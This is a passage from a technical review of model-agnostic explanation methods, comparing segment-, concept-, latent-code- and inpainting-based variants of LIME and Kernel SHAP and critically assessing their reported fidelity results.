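Sun and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Their insertion test restores the units of a masked picture in order of importance, as Telnoff and colleagues did with scanned pages, and a higher score is better. On ImageNet, the method scored 83.4, LIME with superpixels 76.6 and Kernel SHAP 64.5. The deletion test masks the most important units first, so a lower score is better. On that test, the method did only slightly better than LIME, scoring 23.8 against 25.3.

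Much of the insertion score depends on the copied layer. In a separate run, replacing f′ with a linear surrogate lowered the score from 81.8 to 78.1 on ImageNet, and from 87.1 to 74.9 on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. Someone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs has no layer to copy, so the lower scores are the relevant ones for a true black box. The linear surrogate was faster, taking 36 seconds on the ImageNet insertion test compared with 245 for f′.

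*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduced DSEG-LIME, which uses SAM while treating the model being explained as a black box. The method also handles overlapping outlines, such as a person and the person's shirt, which LIME cannot switch on and off independently. It arranges the segments in a tree, placing one segment under another if most of it lies inside the other. LIME first scores only the top level. The user can then ask for a second round that splits the most important segments into their parts, such as a car into doors and windscreen. The software drops segments smaller than 500 pixels and assigns any leftover area to the nearest segment.

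They compared SAM with four older segmentation algorithms on 100 ImageNet photographs, using EfficientNetB4 as the classifier and about the same number of segments per photograph for each algorithm. With plain LIME, hiding the segments chosen as the explanation (at most three) changed the prediction for 72 photographs when SAM produced the segments, and for 33 to 44 when the older algorithms did.

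That gap probably overstates the benefit of object-shaped units. SAM's explanations covered 17% of the picture on average, against 12% to 15% for the others, so more of the picture was hidden. The fill colour may also have widened the gap. Knab and colleagues fitted LIME on pictures whose hidden segments were filled with their own mean colour. This changes a multicoloured object more than a uniform quickshift patch, so LIME had clearer changes to learn from when it used SAM's segments.

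Another of their tests hides segments one at a time until the predicted class changes, and scores the confidence that remains along the way, so lower scores are better. Plain LIME scored 1.12 with SAM, worse than with two of the older algorithms (0.79 and 0.81). Three modified versions of LIME scored between 0.44 and 0.50 with SAM. This gap is odd because all four versions gave nearly the same results on most of the other tests.

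*A Concept-Based Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation Approach for Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Huang and Yao, 2024) introduces ConceptLIME, which also gives LIME a concept representation. *A Faithful and Stable Explanation Method for Image Classification* introduces a successor, SCLIME, and argues that ConceptLIME still does not combine high stability, fidelity and comprehensibility.

Object masks are difficult to use on medical images. *LCE* (Kong, Gong and Wang, 2024) explained a classifier of breast ultrasound images. SAM found few medically meaningful regions in these images, so *LCE* switched to a version of SAM trained on medical images and guided it towards areas that two other explanation methods had marked as important. This makes the regions more relevant, but anything both methods miss is likely to stay out of the representation.

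Their classifier also showed the missingness bias described earlier. It labelled an all-black image "benign" with 96% probability, because benign tumours look much like black patches. Kong and colleagues therefore replaced the black with random pixels that had the same mean and variance as the images in the data set.

The newest segmentation models let users choose the concepts. *SAM 3* (2025), from Meta, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in a picture. Its training data contain 4 million different concept labels. A doctor or a loan officer could use such a tool to test concepts they name themselves, rather than whatever the software outlines by default.

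Masks still can't remove a property of the whole picture, such as a sepia tone. A mask that follows a dog's outline exactly also leaves a dog-shaped grey hole, which the classifier may still recognize as a dog, whereas a ragged superpixel would have hidden part of the outline.

### Rewriting the input

In *Beyond Attribution*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) remove a concept by having a large pre-trained model rewrite the input without it. Their method, UnCLE, changes only the list of units and the backward map in LIME or Kernel SHAP.

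In one UnCLE example, SAM outlines the objects in a photograph, including a child, and each outline becomes an entry in the presence vector. UnCLE then draws random vectors of ones and zeros, as LIME does. If the child's entry is 0, UnCLE passes the picture and the child's outline to Blended Latent Diffusion, an image generator that repaints a marked area, with the instruction "Integrate this area into the background of the image." The generator fills the space with plausible scenery, and LIME fits its usual surrogate to the classifier's outputs for 1,000 such pictures.

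A film review has no outlines, so a language model first has to propose concepts. Liu and colleagues ask it for concepts that a professional reviewer would connect with a good or bad opinion of a film. One illustration has four concepts, each described in a sentence or two, covering questions such as whether the plot is engrossing, the characters are believable or the story is confusing.

For each random vector, DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, writes a new sentence. The prompt requires the sentence to be similar to the original, to be 5 to 20 words long, and to include every concept marked 1 and none marked 0. The model first lists the phrases that will express the concepts and then writes the sentence. The classifier labels it positive or negative, and the surrogate learns how much each concept contributes to the label.

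One of the worked examples in the instructions shows how loosely a sentence can satisfy a concept. The sentence praises a film for the real issues hidden in its "silly and crude storyline". It is supposed to express an exciting plot, on the grounds that real issues imply conflict. Many readers would disagree. If the editor's idea of an "exciting plot" differs from the reader's, the coefficient with that label describes the editor's concept, not the reader's.

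The meaning of 0 is also less clear for text than for a picture. A sentence without an exciting plot might call the plot dull or not mention it at all, and a sentiment classifier would probably respond very differently to the two. The instructions allow either, so the coefficient averages over whichever sentences the editor writes. This breaks the earlier requirement that each code correspond to one input.

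Rewriting can change concepts that masks cannot. Liu and colleagues also built a version whose entries are attributes of objects, such as colour and texture, so that the editor changes the attribute and keeps the object. They also applied UnCLE to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures.

UnCLE's version of LIME is slower than plain LIME, taking 12.3 seconds instead of 2.4 with 1,000 altered pictures. If the user has very little time, the older methods give more faithful explanations, because UnCLE can produce only a few altered pictures in that time.

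### Would the edit check catch unintended changes?

Liu and colleagues tested how reliably the editors follow instructions. They took 250 sentences from each of four text collections and had DeepSeek-V3 write ten altered versions of each sentence. In two of the collections, people had marked the names of persons, places and organisations, and the researchers used a smaller language model to look for these in the new sentences. For the other two collections, film reviews and fake news, they used GPT-4o both to choose the concepts and to judge the results. For photographs from COCO, they used an object detector to check whether the right objects were present.

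They report that 96.8% of the altered inputs met the request on average, but the five results they list, from 94.7% for fake news to 98.1% for photographs, average 97.2%. Rewording the instructions made little difference, and shortening them by about a third lowered the rate by one or two percentage points. A much smaller language model, Qwen2.5 7B, still reached about 92%.

This check covers only the concepts named in the request. An object detector can confirm that the child is gone, but it would not detect that the child's shadow remains or that the light has changed. The check on film reviews is weaker still, because the same model defines the concepts and decides whether a sentence has them. The editor also writes a new sentence instead of making the smallest possible change, so the tone, length and choice of words can all shift at once.

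Unintended changes mostly average out if they occur equally often for every code, but they bias the coefficients if they accompany one concept in particular. Suppose, for example, that a classifier's output depends on whether a picture contains a dog and whether it contains snow. When asked for a picture with snow but no dog, the editor also erases the snow half of the time.

| Picture requested | Output if the editor does as asked | Average output if half the "snow only" pictures lose their snow |
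|---|---|---|
| Dog and snow | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Dog only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Snow only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The 0.25 is halfway between 0.40 and 0.10, because half of those pictures now contain neither. If all four kinds of picture are equally common and have equal weight, each coefficient is the average change in output from adding the concept. With correct edits,

dog = [(0.90 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.10)] / 2 = 0.50

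snow = [(0.90 − 0.60) + (0.40 − 0.10)] / 2 = 0.30.

With the faulty edits,

dog = [(0.90 − 0.25) + (0.60 − 0.10)] / 2 = 0.575

snow = [(0.90 − 0.60) + (0.25 − 0.10)] / 2 = 0.225.

The classifier has not changed, but the dog now appears more than two and a half times as important as the snow, up from about one and two-thirds times. The surrogate's R² on these pictures would still be 0.93, so the distortion would be hard to detect from the fit.

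All of these pictures pass a check that only confirms the dog is gone, but one in eight fails if the check also tests for snow. Failures as rare as those Liu and colleagues measured would matter much less. Even if 3.2% of all the pictures failed, and every failure were a "snow only" picture without snow, the coefficients would be 0.52 and 0.28. Changes that nobody checks for are a bigger risk, because they could occur at any rate.

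Correlated concepts can cause trouble again through the editor. Goyal and colleagues warned that a generator may add a concept that usually accompanies the requested one. It may also remove one. UnCLE's image editor is partly protected because it repaints only a marked area, so most of the snow around a dog should remain, but its text editor has no such restriction. A wider check could score each original and its altered version for many concepts that the request did not mention, and report which tend to change with the requested one. The scores would be imperfect, as in InterVLS, but they would only have to flag suspicious edits, not explain the model.

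### How much more faithful are the explanations?

Liu and colleagues compared UnCLE with plain LIME and Kernel SHAP using deletion tests. They masked the k% of units in each input that the explanation ranked most important, measured how far the model's probability for its original answer fell, and averaged the fall over all k from 1 to 100. A larger fall means the explanation picked out units that mattered more to the model. They tested two language models (BERT and the newer DeepSeek-V3), three image classifiers, and Qwen2.5-VL.

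In Liu and colleagues' tests, UnCLE increased the average fall by 0.164 for LIME and 0.151 for Kernel SHAP, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible. For a vision transformer classifying Caltech-101 pictures, for example, LIME's figure rose from 0.473 to 0.645. UnCLE also reduced how often the model's answer stayed the same after the masking, by 14.8 percentage points for LIME and 13.8 for Kernel SHAP.

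For these comparisons they used the neighbourhood of the older methods, which alters inputs by masking words and patches. This should favour plain LIME, which fits its surrogate to such inputs, so the gain is more convincing than it would have been on rewritten inputs. However, the tests mask a percentage of the units rather than of the pixels, and an object is often larger than a superpixel.

UnCLE replaces both quickshift's patches and the grey fill, so the gain could also come from the units alone. Explain Any Concept helps to separate the two changes because it also uses SAM's outlines but masks them. In deletion tests on nine combinations of image classifier and data set, UnCLE's version of Kernel SHAP always produced a larger average fall than Explain Any Concept, by 0.06 to 0.13. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from the rewriting, although the two methods also use different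 surrogates.

UnCLE also works with explanations other than coefficients. Anchors produces rules that are sufficient for a prediction, and LORE produces rules from a decision tree, including rules for what would change the prediction. With concepts, the rules covered more of the neighbourhood (by 11.2 points for Anchors and 9.5 for LORE) and were right more often (by 13.0 and 10.6 points).

For the comparison with other concept methods, Liu and colleagues changed the test. They asked how often an explanation correctly predicts whether the model will keep its original answer on an altered input, and they used a concept-level neighbourhood. The other methods for text were TBM, which builds a classifier on concepts proposed by a language model, and LACOAT, which finds concepts in a model's internal representations. These are the averages over the nine image settings and four text settings:

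| Method | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Explain Any Concept | 80.0% | – |
| ConceptLIME | 78.3% | – |
| TBM | – | 79.4% |
| LACOAT | – | 70.3% |
| Kernel SHAP with UnCLE | 86.8% | 85.3% |
| UnCLE, all forms of explanation combined | 91.0% | 90.6% |

This time the choice of neighbourhood favours UnCLE, which fits its surrogates to inputs where an editor has switched concepts on and off. Explain Any Concept fits its surrogate to masked pictures. Part of the gap of about seven points between Explain Any Concept and Kernel SHAP with UnCLE may exist because UnCLE's surrogates were fitted to the kind of input used in the comparison. The last row also benefits from combining coefficients with rules and counterfactuals, which gives the reader more information.

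In the text experiments, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the sentences and, in half of the settings, was also the classifier being explained. Its own sentences might be unusually easy for it to classify, but this does not seem to have inflated the scores, which were slightly higher when the classifier was BERT.

Liu and colleagues also added a concept that correlated with an existing one, and the explanation's accuracy on film reviews fell only from 92.6% to 91.9%. They conclude that UnCLE is robust to correlation. The test shows that the explanation still predicts the model's answers well, but not that it credits the right concept. The surrogate in the dog-and-snow example also predicted well, yet it gave the dog credit that belonged to the snow. Testing whether the credit is correct would require a model whose dependence on each concept is known in advance, like the network that Goyal and colleagues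 trained on coloured bars.

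## Can the representation be learned from data without concept labels?

Concept-based methods often start from names, such as "sofa" or "exciting plot". The methods in this section find units in the data first and leave the naming until later. Tables are the easiest case because their columns already have names that we can use for the learned units.

### Learning units for tables

An early example is RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu published in 2008. As Sokol and Flach describe it, RuleFit trains a random forest (a collection of decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data) and turns the paths through the trees into rules, such as "income below 20,000 and more than two late payments". Each rule becomes a yes-or-no entry, and a linear model gives each entry a weight. If the trees learn from a black-box model's outputs, the rules mark where its behaviour changes.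 Unlike LIME's ranges, a rule can combine several columns. The weakness is that the rules overlap. Someone who earns 15,000 satisfies both "below 20,000" and "below 30,000", so each rule's weight is hard to interpret without the other's.

A single decision tree avoids this because each row of the table ends up in exactly one leaf. Sokol and Flach compared tree leaves with LIME's quartile ranges on four public data sets. They scored each partition by how much the target varied within a region, using the mean squared error for numerical targets and weighting each region by the number of rows in it. They fitted some partitions to the whole table and others only to rows near the one being explained. On house prices and diabetes progression, they report how many leaves a tree needed before it beat the quartile ranges:

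| Data | Rows used | Regions with quartile ranges | Tree leaves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | All | 441 | 80 |
| House prices | Nearby | 337 | 64 |
| Diabetes | All | 428 | 224 |
| Diabetes | Nearby | 245 | 112 |

These are the quartile ranges before LIME reduces them to ones and zeros. This step merges regions and made the scores worse, so trees needed even fewer leaves to score better than LIME's actual representation.

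The trees had an advantage because they are built to minimise this score and were tested on the same rows they were trained on. The targets were the true values in the data, used in place of a black-box model's outputs. The housing data has only 506 rows and the diabetes data 442, so the quartile regions held about one row each, and a region with one row has no variation. The housing tree matched the quartile regions' score with 80 leaves, or about six houses per leaf, which suggests that it found real groups, but the diabetes tree used 224 leaves for 442 patients, which is close to memorising the table.

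A tree with 80 leaves is too large to read in full, but explaining one prediction requires only the path to one leaf. If the tree is balanced, that path has six or seven conditions, all stated in terms of named columns.

### Compressing an input into a code

A tree fitted to a photograph would produce conditions like "pixel 412 is darker than 0.3". For images and text, the units usually come from an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks that learn together. The encoder e turns an input x into a short list of numbers, the code z = e(x), and the decoder d turns the code back into an input. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 brightness values, and its code might have four. Training minimises the average reconstruction error

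‖x − d(e(x))‖².

Four numbers can't store 784 pixels separately, so the networks have to rely on features that handwritten digits share, such as slant, stroke thickness and closed loops.

An ordinary autoencoder guarantees nothing about codes it never met in training. A code halfway between a 3 and an 8 may decode to a smudge, which is a problem for a surrogate that needs many new codes. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is designed to fill these gaps. Its encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent factor, and the decoder receives a random draw from the resulting bell curve. Training minimises

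−E[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the reconstruction error, measured by how improbable the original input is under the decoder. In the second, q(z|x) is the encoder's bell curve and p(z) is the prior, usually a standard normal distribution with independent factors. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z). With that prior, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) for one factor, which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. This term keeps the encoder from scattering its codes or shrinking the bell curves to points, so neighbouring curves overlap and the codes between them usually decode to something plausible. Drawing a code from the prior and decoding it gives a new input. Several variants strengthen the second term or penalize dependence between the factors to try to disentangle the code.

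### Fitting the surrogate to codes

The encoder is the forward map and the decoder is the backward map. To explain a prediction for x, the explainer computes z = e(x), samples codes z′ near z, decodes them, and collects the black-box model's outputs f(d(z′)). It then fits a tree or a linear model g so that g(z′) ≈ f(d(z′)). The explainer needs no removal operation, because changing a factor produces a different plausible input with nothing missing. Unlike LIME's maps, the same encoder and decoder work for every input of that kind.

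However, the black-box model receives only the reconstruction of x and the reconstruction's neighbours, never x itself. If the model relies on a fine texture that the autoencoder drops, no surrogate trained on the codes can reveal that reliance.

*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) follows this plan in ABELE, an explainer for image classifiers. ABELE uses an adversarial autoencoder, which replaces the KL term with a third network, the discriminator, trained to distinguish the encoder's codes from samples of the prior. ABELE later uses the discriminator to discard any sampled code that scores below 0.5. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, searches for codes close to z on both sides of the model's decision. ABELE then fits a decision tree to these codes. The path that z follows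 through the tree gives a rule for the prediction, and ABELE also looks for paths to other classes that break as few of the rule's conditions as possible.

A rule like "factor 2 below 0.7 and factor 4 above −0.3" would mean nothing to a reader, so ABELE shows pictures instead. It decodes latent codes that satisfy the rule into exemplars, which the model puts in the same class as the original. It decodes codes from the other paths into counter-exemplars, which the model classifies differently. In one example, the model still classifies a digit as a 9 as long as the top of its loop is closed, but classifies a counter-exemplar with a gap there as a 4. ABELE also subtracts each exemplar from the original, pixel by pixel, and displays the median difference as a map. Areas with no difference are supposed to be essential to the class. That interpretation is risky, since the exemplars may share a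 feature only because all the training pictures do. If every coat in the data has sleeves, the sleeves will look essential whether or not the classifier uses them.

Guidotti and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of the neighbourhood on which the surrogate gives the same class as the model. ABELE scored higher than LIME on all three image collections when the model was a random forest, but LIME scored slightly higher when it was a neural network. ABELE's scores varied much less from picture to picture. According to their formula, ABELE's tree is tested on the same codes it was trained on, so its score measures how well the tree fits those codes, not how well it predicts the model's class for new pictures.

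The score also doesn't measure what the autoencoder lost. The codes had 4 numbers for handwritten digits, 8 for pictures of clothing and 16 for small colour photographs. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the root-mean-square reconstruction error was 44 for digits outside the autoencoder's training set. For the photographs, it was 20 on training images and 45 on others, which suggests that the autoencoder had partly memorised its training set.

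*Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023) applies ABELE to medical images. *Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* (2025) builds on ABELE with a method that prepares explanation material in advance, for cases where explanations are needed quickly.

### Sentences decoded from random codes

XSPELLS applies the procedure to short texts. It encodes a message with a VAE, samples 600 random codes and keeps the 200 nearest to the message's code. It then decodes these into sentences and fits a decision tree to the classifier's labels for them. The explanation consists of five exemplars, five counter-exemplars and the most frequent words in each group. Unlike LIME, XSPELLS can show words that were not in the original message. For example, when a neural network marked "Check out this video on youtube" as spam, the exemplars included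 "yeah check out this playlist on youtube".

Its developers report that the trees matched the classifiers on 97% to 99% of the neighbourhood, against 21% to 71% for LIME. As with ABELE, they tested each tree on the same codes they used to train it. LIME's low figures are also suspicious because all the tasks had two classes, so reversing the answers of a surrogate that agreed with the classifier 21% of the time would raise its agreement to 79%. The low figures probably reflect how the developers converted LIME's output into a class more than they reflect LIME itself.

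Text is also harder to decode than digits. A VAE trained on the few thousand available messages reconstructed unseen ones so badly that the developers switched to a VAE pretrained on Wikipedia. Two papers that propose competing methods also report problems. *XPROAX* (2021) lists XSPELLS outputs such as "every i may" and "lousy range only", and *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) criticises ABELE and XSPELLS for neighbourhoods that are either too uniform or too far from the original text. Competitors have reason to pick bad examples, but the developers' own results include similar ones, such as the counter-exemplar "the rules section shuffle 5 song videos" for the YouTube message.

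The size of the code is a likely cause. XSPELLS uses at least 500 latent factors. Random codes drawn from a normal distribution with that many dimensions typically differ by only a few per cent in their distance from any given code, so keeping the nearest 200 of 600 does little to make the neighbourhood local. ABELE's codes are much shorter, but short codes lose more detail.

### Letting the black-box model shape the code

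ABELE and XSPELLS train their autoencoders without consulting the black-box model, so the factors describe whatever varies in the data. Much of that may be irrelevant to the prediction. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, divide the code into factors α, which should affect the classifier's output Y, and factors β, which should not. The decoder g builds an input from both, and training maximises

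I(α; Y) + λ · D(p(g(α, β)), p(X)).

I is mutual information, so the first term rewards factors that are highly informative about the output. D measures how closely the generated inputs resemble the real data X, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. If λ is too small, α can push the decoder towards pictures that change the output but never occur in the data.

Mutual information normally measures association, which can mislead, as in the coloured bars example in the previous section. Here, α and β are drawn independently, so nothing else varies along with α. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that in this case the mutual information equals a measure of causal influence, defined by what happens to Y when someone sets α by hand. The proof concerns the factors of the generative model, and a single factor can still encode two properties that are correlated in the training pictures.

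They choose the number of factors in stages, starting with only β factors and adding more until the generated data stops improving. They then convert β factors into α factors one at a time until the influence on the output stops rising. For a network that separates handwritten 3s from 8s, this gave one α factor and seven β factors. Changing α opened or closed the loops that distinguish the digits and changed the prediction, while changing the β factors altered slant and thickness without changing the prediction. LIME's highlighted patches can't distinguish a loop from its thickness, because both occupy the same pixels.

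In a second test, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, with two α factors and four β factors. They replaced one factor at a time with a random value. The classifier's accuracy dropped considerably when they replaced an α factor and hardly at all when they replaced a β factor. This supports the division between α and β factors, although training had selected the α factors for that effect.

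Their method is related to surrogate explanation, but it shows the reader a row of pictures in which one factor gradually changes, rather than fitting a simple model to imitate the classifier. Training also requires the classifier's gradients, which a true black box does not provide.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SurroCBM*, add the missing surrogate and explain several classifiers of the same data at once. An encoder produces the factors, a mask of ones and zeros selects which factors each classifier's explanation may use, and a soft decision tree turns the selected factors into a prediction. Each node of a soft tree computes a weighted sum of the factors and leans left or right by degrees, so ordinary training methods can adjust it. Everything trains together to minimise

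L_I + λ₁L_F + λ₂L_E.

L_I is the VAE loss given above. L_F is the difference between the surrogate's outputs and those of the black-box models. L_E adds up the statistical dependence between factors, the number of factors that the mask lets through, and the complexity of the trees. After a first round of training, Pan and colleagues use the decoder to generate extra training pictures. They hold the factors relevant to one classifier fixed, redraw the others at random, and train the whole system on the resulting pictures.

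They tested this on pictures of three-digit numbers made up of 0, 1 and 5, with six factors and four classifiers:

| What the classifier predicts | Factors used | Surrogate's accuracy | With generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first digit | 1 | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Whether the number is odd or even | 1 | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| Whether the last two digits match | 2 | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| The sum of the digits | 3 | 51.6% | 73.2% |

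Pan and colleagues attribute the poor result on sums to the ten possible totals. Addition is easy to describe to a person, but a tree needs a separate region for every combination of digits that gives a different total. The tree used 27 nodes and was still wrong about a quarter of the time.

The test is also favourable. The pictures consist of three separate digits and the classifiers make predictions about those digits, so good factors exist and the classifiers' outputs help to identify them. Pan and colleagues then named the factors by changing one at a time and looking at the decoded pictures. This works if a factor changes only the last digit, but not if it changes the slant as well.

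### Equally good codes with different meanings

Nothing in the data prevents such mixtures. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that learning a disentangled code is impossible without supervision or built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. For any code with at least two independent factors, there are infinitely many others that have the same distribution and generate the same data, but in which every factor depends on all of the original ones. An algorithm therefore cannot identify the disentangled code from the data alone.

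Suppose a code for handwritten digits has two factors with a standard normal prior, and z₁ controls stroke thickness while z₂ controls slant. The black-box model's output depends on thickness alone, and a linear surrogate recovers this:

g = 1·z₁ + 0·z₂.

Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

A standard normal distribution in two dimensions is perfectly round, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent and have the same distribution as before. A decoder that first rotates the code back and then proceeds as usual generates exactly the same pictures. Since z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, the surrogate becomes

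g = 0.71·u₁ + 0.71·u₂.

For a digit with z = (1.0, 0.2), the rotated code is (0.57, 0.85), and both surrogates predict 1.0. They agree on every other digit too, so they have the same R². But the first surrogate gives all its weight to one factor, while the second weights both rotated coordinates equally. A reader who tries to name u₁ will see thickness and slant change together. The rotated code therefore fails the alignment condition, although no test of the surrogate's fit would show this.

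The proof also works for factors that are not normally distributed. If they are uniform, for instance, one can convert each to a normal variable, rotate them and convert them back.

A tree does respond to the rotation, because its splits follow the axes. If the model classifies a digit as "thick" when z₁ is above zero, one split on z₁ matches the model perfectly, but one split on u₁ matches it only 75% of the time. A tree on the rotated code needs further splits to approximate the diagonal boundary in steps. Showing exemplars reduces the effect, because the decoded pictures are the same under either code and a large enough tree will sort them almost identically. The rotation therefore affects ABELE and XSPELLS less than a method that displays a weight for each factor, but their readers have to work out what the exemplars have in common.

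Disentanglement methods may still work in practice despite the impossibility theorem, because the theorem concerns arbitrary data, while real data has structure that a network may happen to exploit. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, using six methods at six strengths each, with 50 random starting points per strength. The random start and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some models learned good codes, but the researchers could not identify them without the true factor labels. Retraining the autoencoder could therefore change the units of a surrogate's explanation even if the black-box model stays the same.

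### What extra information fixes the factors

Full concept labels would be enough to learn the representation, but much less supervision can also work. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) distinguishes complete labels for a few examples from weak labels that typically cover the whole data set. Weak labels often come as pairs of inputs. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) shows that pairs which share some of their factors can rule out codes that mix factors.

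The rotation example shows why. Take two digits with the same thickness and different slants, z = (1.0, 0.2) and z = (1.0, −0.8). In the original code, only the second number changes. In the rotated code, the digits become (0.57, 0.85) and (1.27, 0.14), so both numbers change. A learning method that uses the fact that the two digits have something in common, and searches for codes in which some factors stay the same, will select the original code.

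The theorem requires the factors to be continuous and independent, and the true process that turns factors into inputs to be smooth and reversible. For each factor, it must also be possible to draw two pairs that both hold that factor fixed but have no other fixed factor in common. Under these conditions, every model that matches the distribution of pairs is disentangled, except that it may reorder the factors and stretch each one. Nobody has to know which factors a pair shares, or how many. Neighbouring frames of a video are a natural source of pairs, since most of a scene stays the same from one frame to the next. A collection of unrelated photographs or loan applications has no such pairs, and its properties are rarely independent.

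*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses when weak supervision is enough to separate the factors. It covers labels for only some of the factors, pairs that match on a chosen factor, and pairs ranked by a chosen factor, such as the thickness of two digits. The last two are easy to collect from a reader, who can often tell which of two pictures has more of something without putting a number on it. They also tie the factor to a property the reader has in mind. Video frames may separate the factors too, but someone still has to look at the decoded pictures and name each factor.

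The black-box model's outputs also provide information, and obtaining them requires only queries. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier and normally distributed data with equal spread in all directions, their single α factor must point in the direction in which the classifier's output changes. In the digit example, this would select thickness and rule out the rotated code. The β factors can still rotate among themselves, but this does little harm because the prediction does not depend on them.

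The ambiguity returns with two α factors. Rotating the pair changes neither the information it carries about the output nor the pictures it generates, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' objective cannot determine what each factor means separately, including for the clothing classifier. They accept this ambiguity because they set out to separate what matters to the classifier from what doesn't, without requiring each factor to match a human concept.

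SurroCBM's mask helps here because a rotated code would need two factors to predict whether a number is odd, and the penalty on the mask favours using only one. The benefit depends on having several classifiers that use different properties. If someone wants to explain a single model that uses thickness and slant together, the mask does not help separate them, and they would need pairs or labels.

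## What changes when a generative model fills in what was removed?

Generative filling keeps units that readers already know, such as image patches, words and table columns, and changes only what replaces the removed ones. A surrogate fitted to latent codes never has to remove anything, but it gives up those units. UnCLE's editors also produce plausible replacements, but they switch concepts instead of patches, words or columns.

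### Drawing the missing part from a distribution

Let x_S be the part of an input that a presence vector keeps, and x_R the part it removes. With a fixed colour c, the black-box model receives a single altered input and returns f(x_S, c). A generative model replaces c with draws from the conditional distribution p(x_R | x_S), which gives the probability of each possible filling in view of everything that remains. The model's output for the kept part is then an average over fillings:

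v(S) = E[f(x_S, x_R) | x_S] ≈ (1/K) · Σ f(x_S, x_R⁽ᵏ⁾),

where the sum runs over K independent draws. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, use this definition for tables, and the methods for images and text approximate the same average.

Filling in the removed region with a generative model changes what a coefficient means. If LIME replaces a patch of snow around a husky with grey, the patch's coefficient reflects the difference in the classifier's output between snow and grey. If a generative model fills the patch instead, the coefficient reflects the difference between the original snow and whatever usually surrounds a husky in such a scene. That may well be more snow, in which case the coefficient will be small even if the classifier relies on snow.

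Nobody knows the true conditional distribution of photographs or sentences, so each method depends on how well its network approximates it. Image methods usually generate one filling per presence vector (K = 1), and the averaging happens in the regression across a thousand vectors. A text method that replaces a single word can try every likely replacement.

### LIME-G and the trouble with grey patches

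Agarwal and Nguyen introduced LIME-G in 2019, in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. The method passes the picture and the removed patches to DeepFill, a network trained to fill holes in pictures, and is otherwise the same as LIME.

They made 500 altered pictures from each of 200 photographs and looked at the classifier's labels. With grey patches, about a fifth of the pictures received one of three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). With patches filled by DeepFill, the labels were spread almost evenly. In a photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog, grey patches pushed the probability of the breed close to zero whichever patches were missing. This left the regression little variation to fit, and the explanation changed from run to run. With filled patches, the probability usually stayed high unless the dog's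 eye was removed.

Agarwal and Nguyen also erased the bird from 1,000 photographs and checked how often Inception v3 still recognised it. The model recognised the bird in 92.3% of the originals, 26.4% of the pictures with the bird blurred, 13.3% with it greyed out and 8.9% with it painted out by DeepFill. Greying out the bird leaves its outline visible, which evidently still helps the model recognise it.

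The explanations improved less than these results might suggest. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the boxes drawn from LIME's explanations missed the labelled object 28.1% of the time, compared with 26.6% for those drawn from LIME-G's. The deletion score, where lower is better, fell from 0.136 to 0.117. The deletion test sets the most important pixels to zero, which should favour plain LIME, so the gain is probably real.

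When Agarwal and Nguyen removed the background from 50 bird photographs, DeepFill filled the space with feathers and beaks, because it had learned to fill holes using the surrounding scenery. This weakness matters for LIME in particular, because LIME switches off half the patches at random, so DeepFill often has to generate background from what is left of the object.

### LILI and the rose hips

In July 2026, Lindl and colleagues replaced DeepFill with LaMa, a newer network whose layers apply Fourier transforms to use information from the whole picture at once. Their method, LILI (Leveraging Inpainting for Local Interpretability), ranked the band-aid first in the picture where eight fixed fill rules had failed.

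A better inpainting network creates a new problem because it can redraw the object that was removed. In one photograph, the removed region covered three rose hips, but the superpixel boundaries left slivers of their edges visible, and LaMa redrew all three from those slivers. The presence vector recorded the rose hips as absent, although the classifier received a picture that contained them.

The effect on the explanation is easy to work out. Suppose the filler restores the removed object with probability p, and the classifier's average output is f₀ when it doesn't. The measured effect of removing the object is then

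f(x) − [p · f(x) + (1 − p) · f₀] = (1 − p) · (f(x) − f₀).

If a generative model restores the removed object in nine out of ten fills, the object appears only a tenth as important as it would if it stayed removed. Filling with the mean colour causes a similar error.

LILI therefore enlarges each removed patch by m pixels on every side before LaMa fills it. The software computes the enlarged patches once per photograph and merges those that a presence vector switches off. With the edges covered, LaMa replaced the rose hips with background. In other examples, enlarging the patches by eight pixels made the object disappear and the classifier's confidence fall sharply. LaMa had left both nearly intact without the enlargement.

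Lindl and colleagues compared the three methods on ImageNet photographs, with Inception v3 as the classifier. The ranges cover enlargements from zero to eight pixels:

| Method | Fréchet distance (lower is more realistic) | Saliency score (lower is better) | Rank agreement between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
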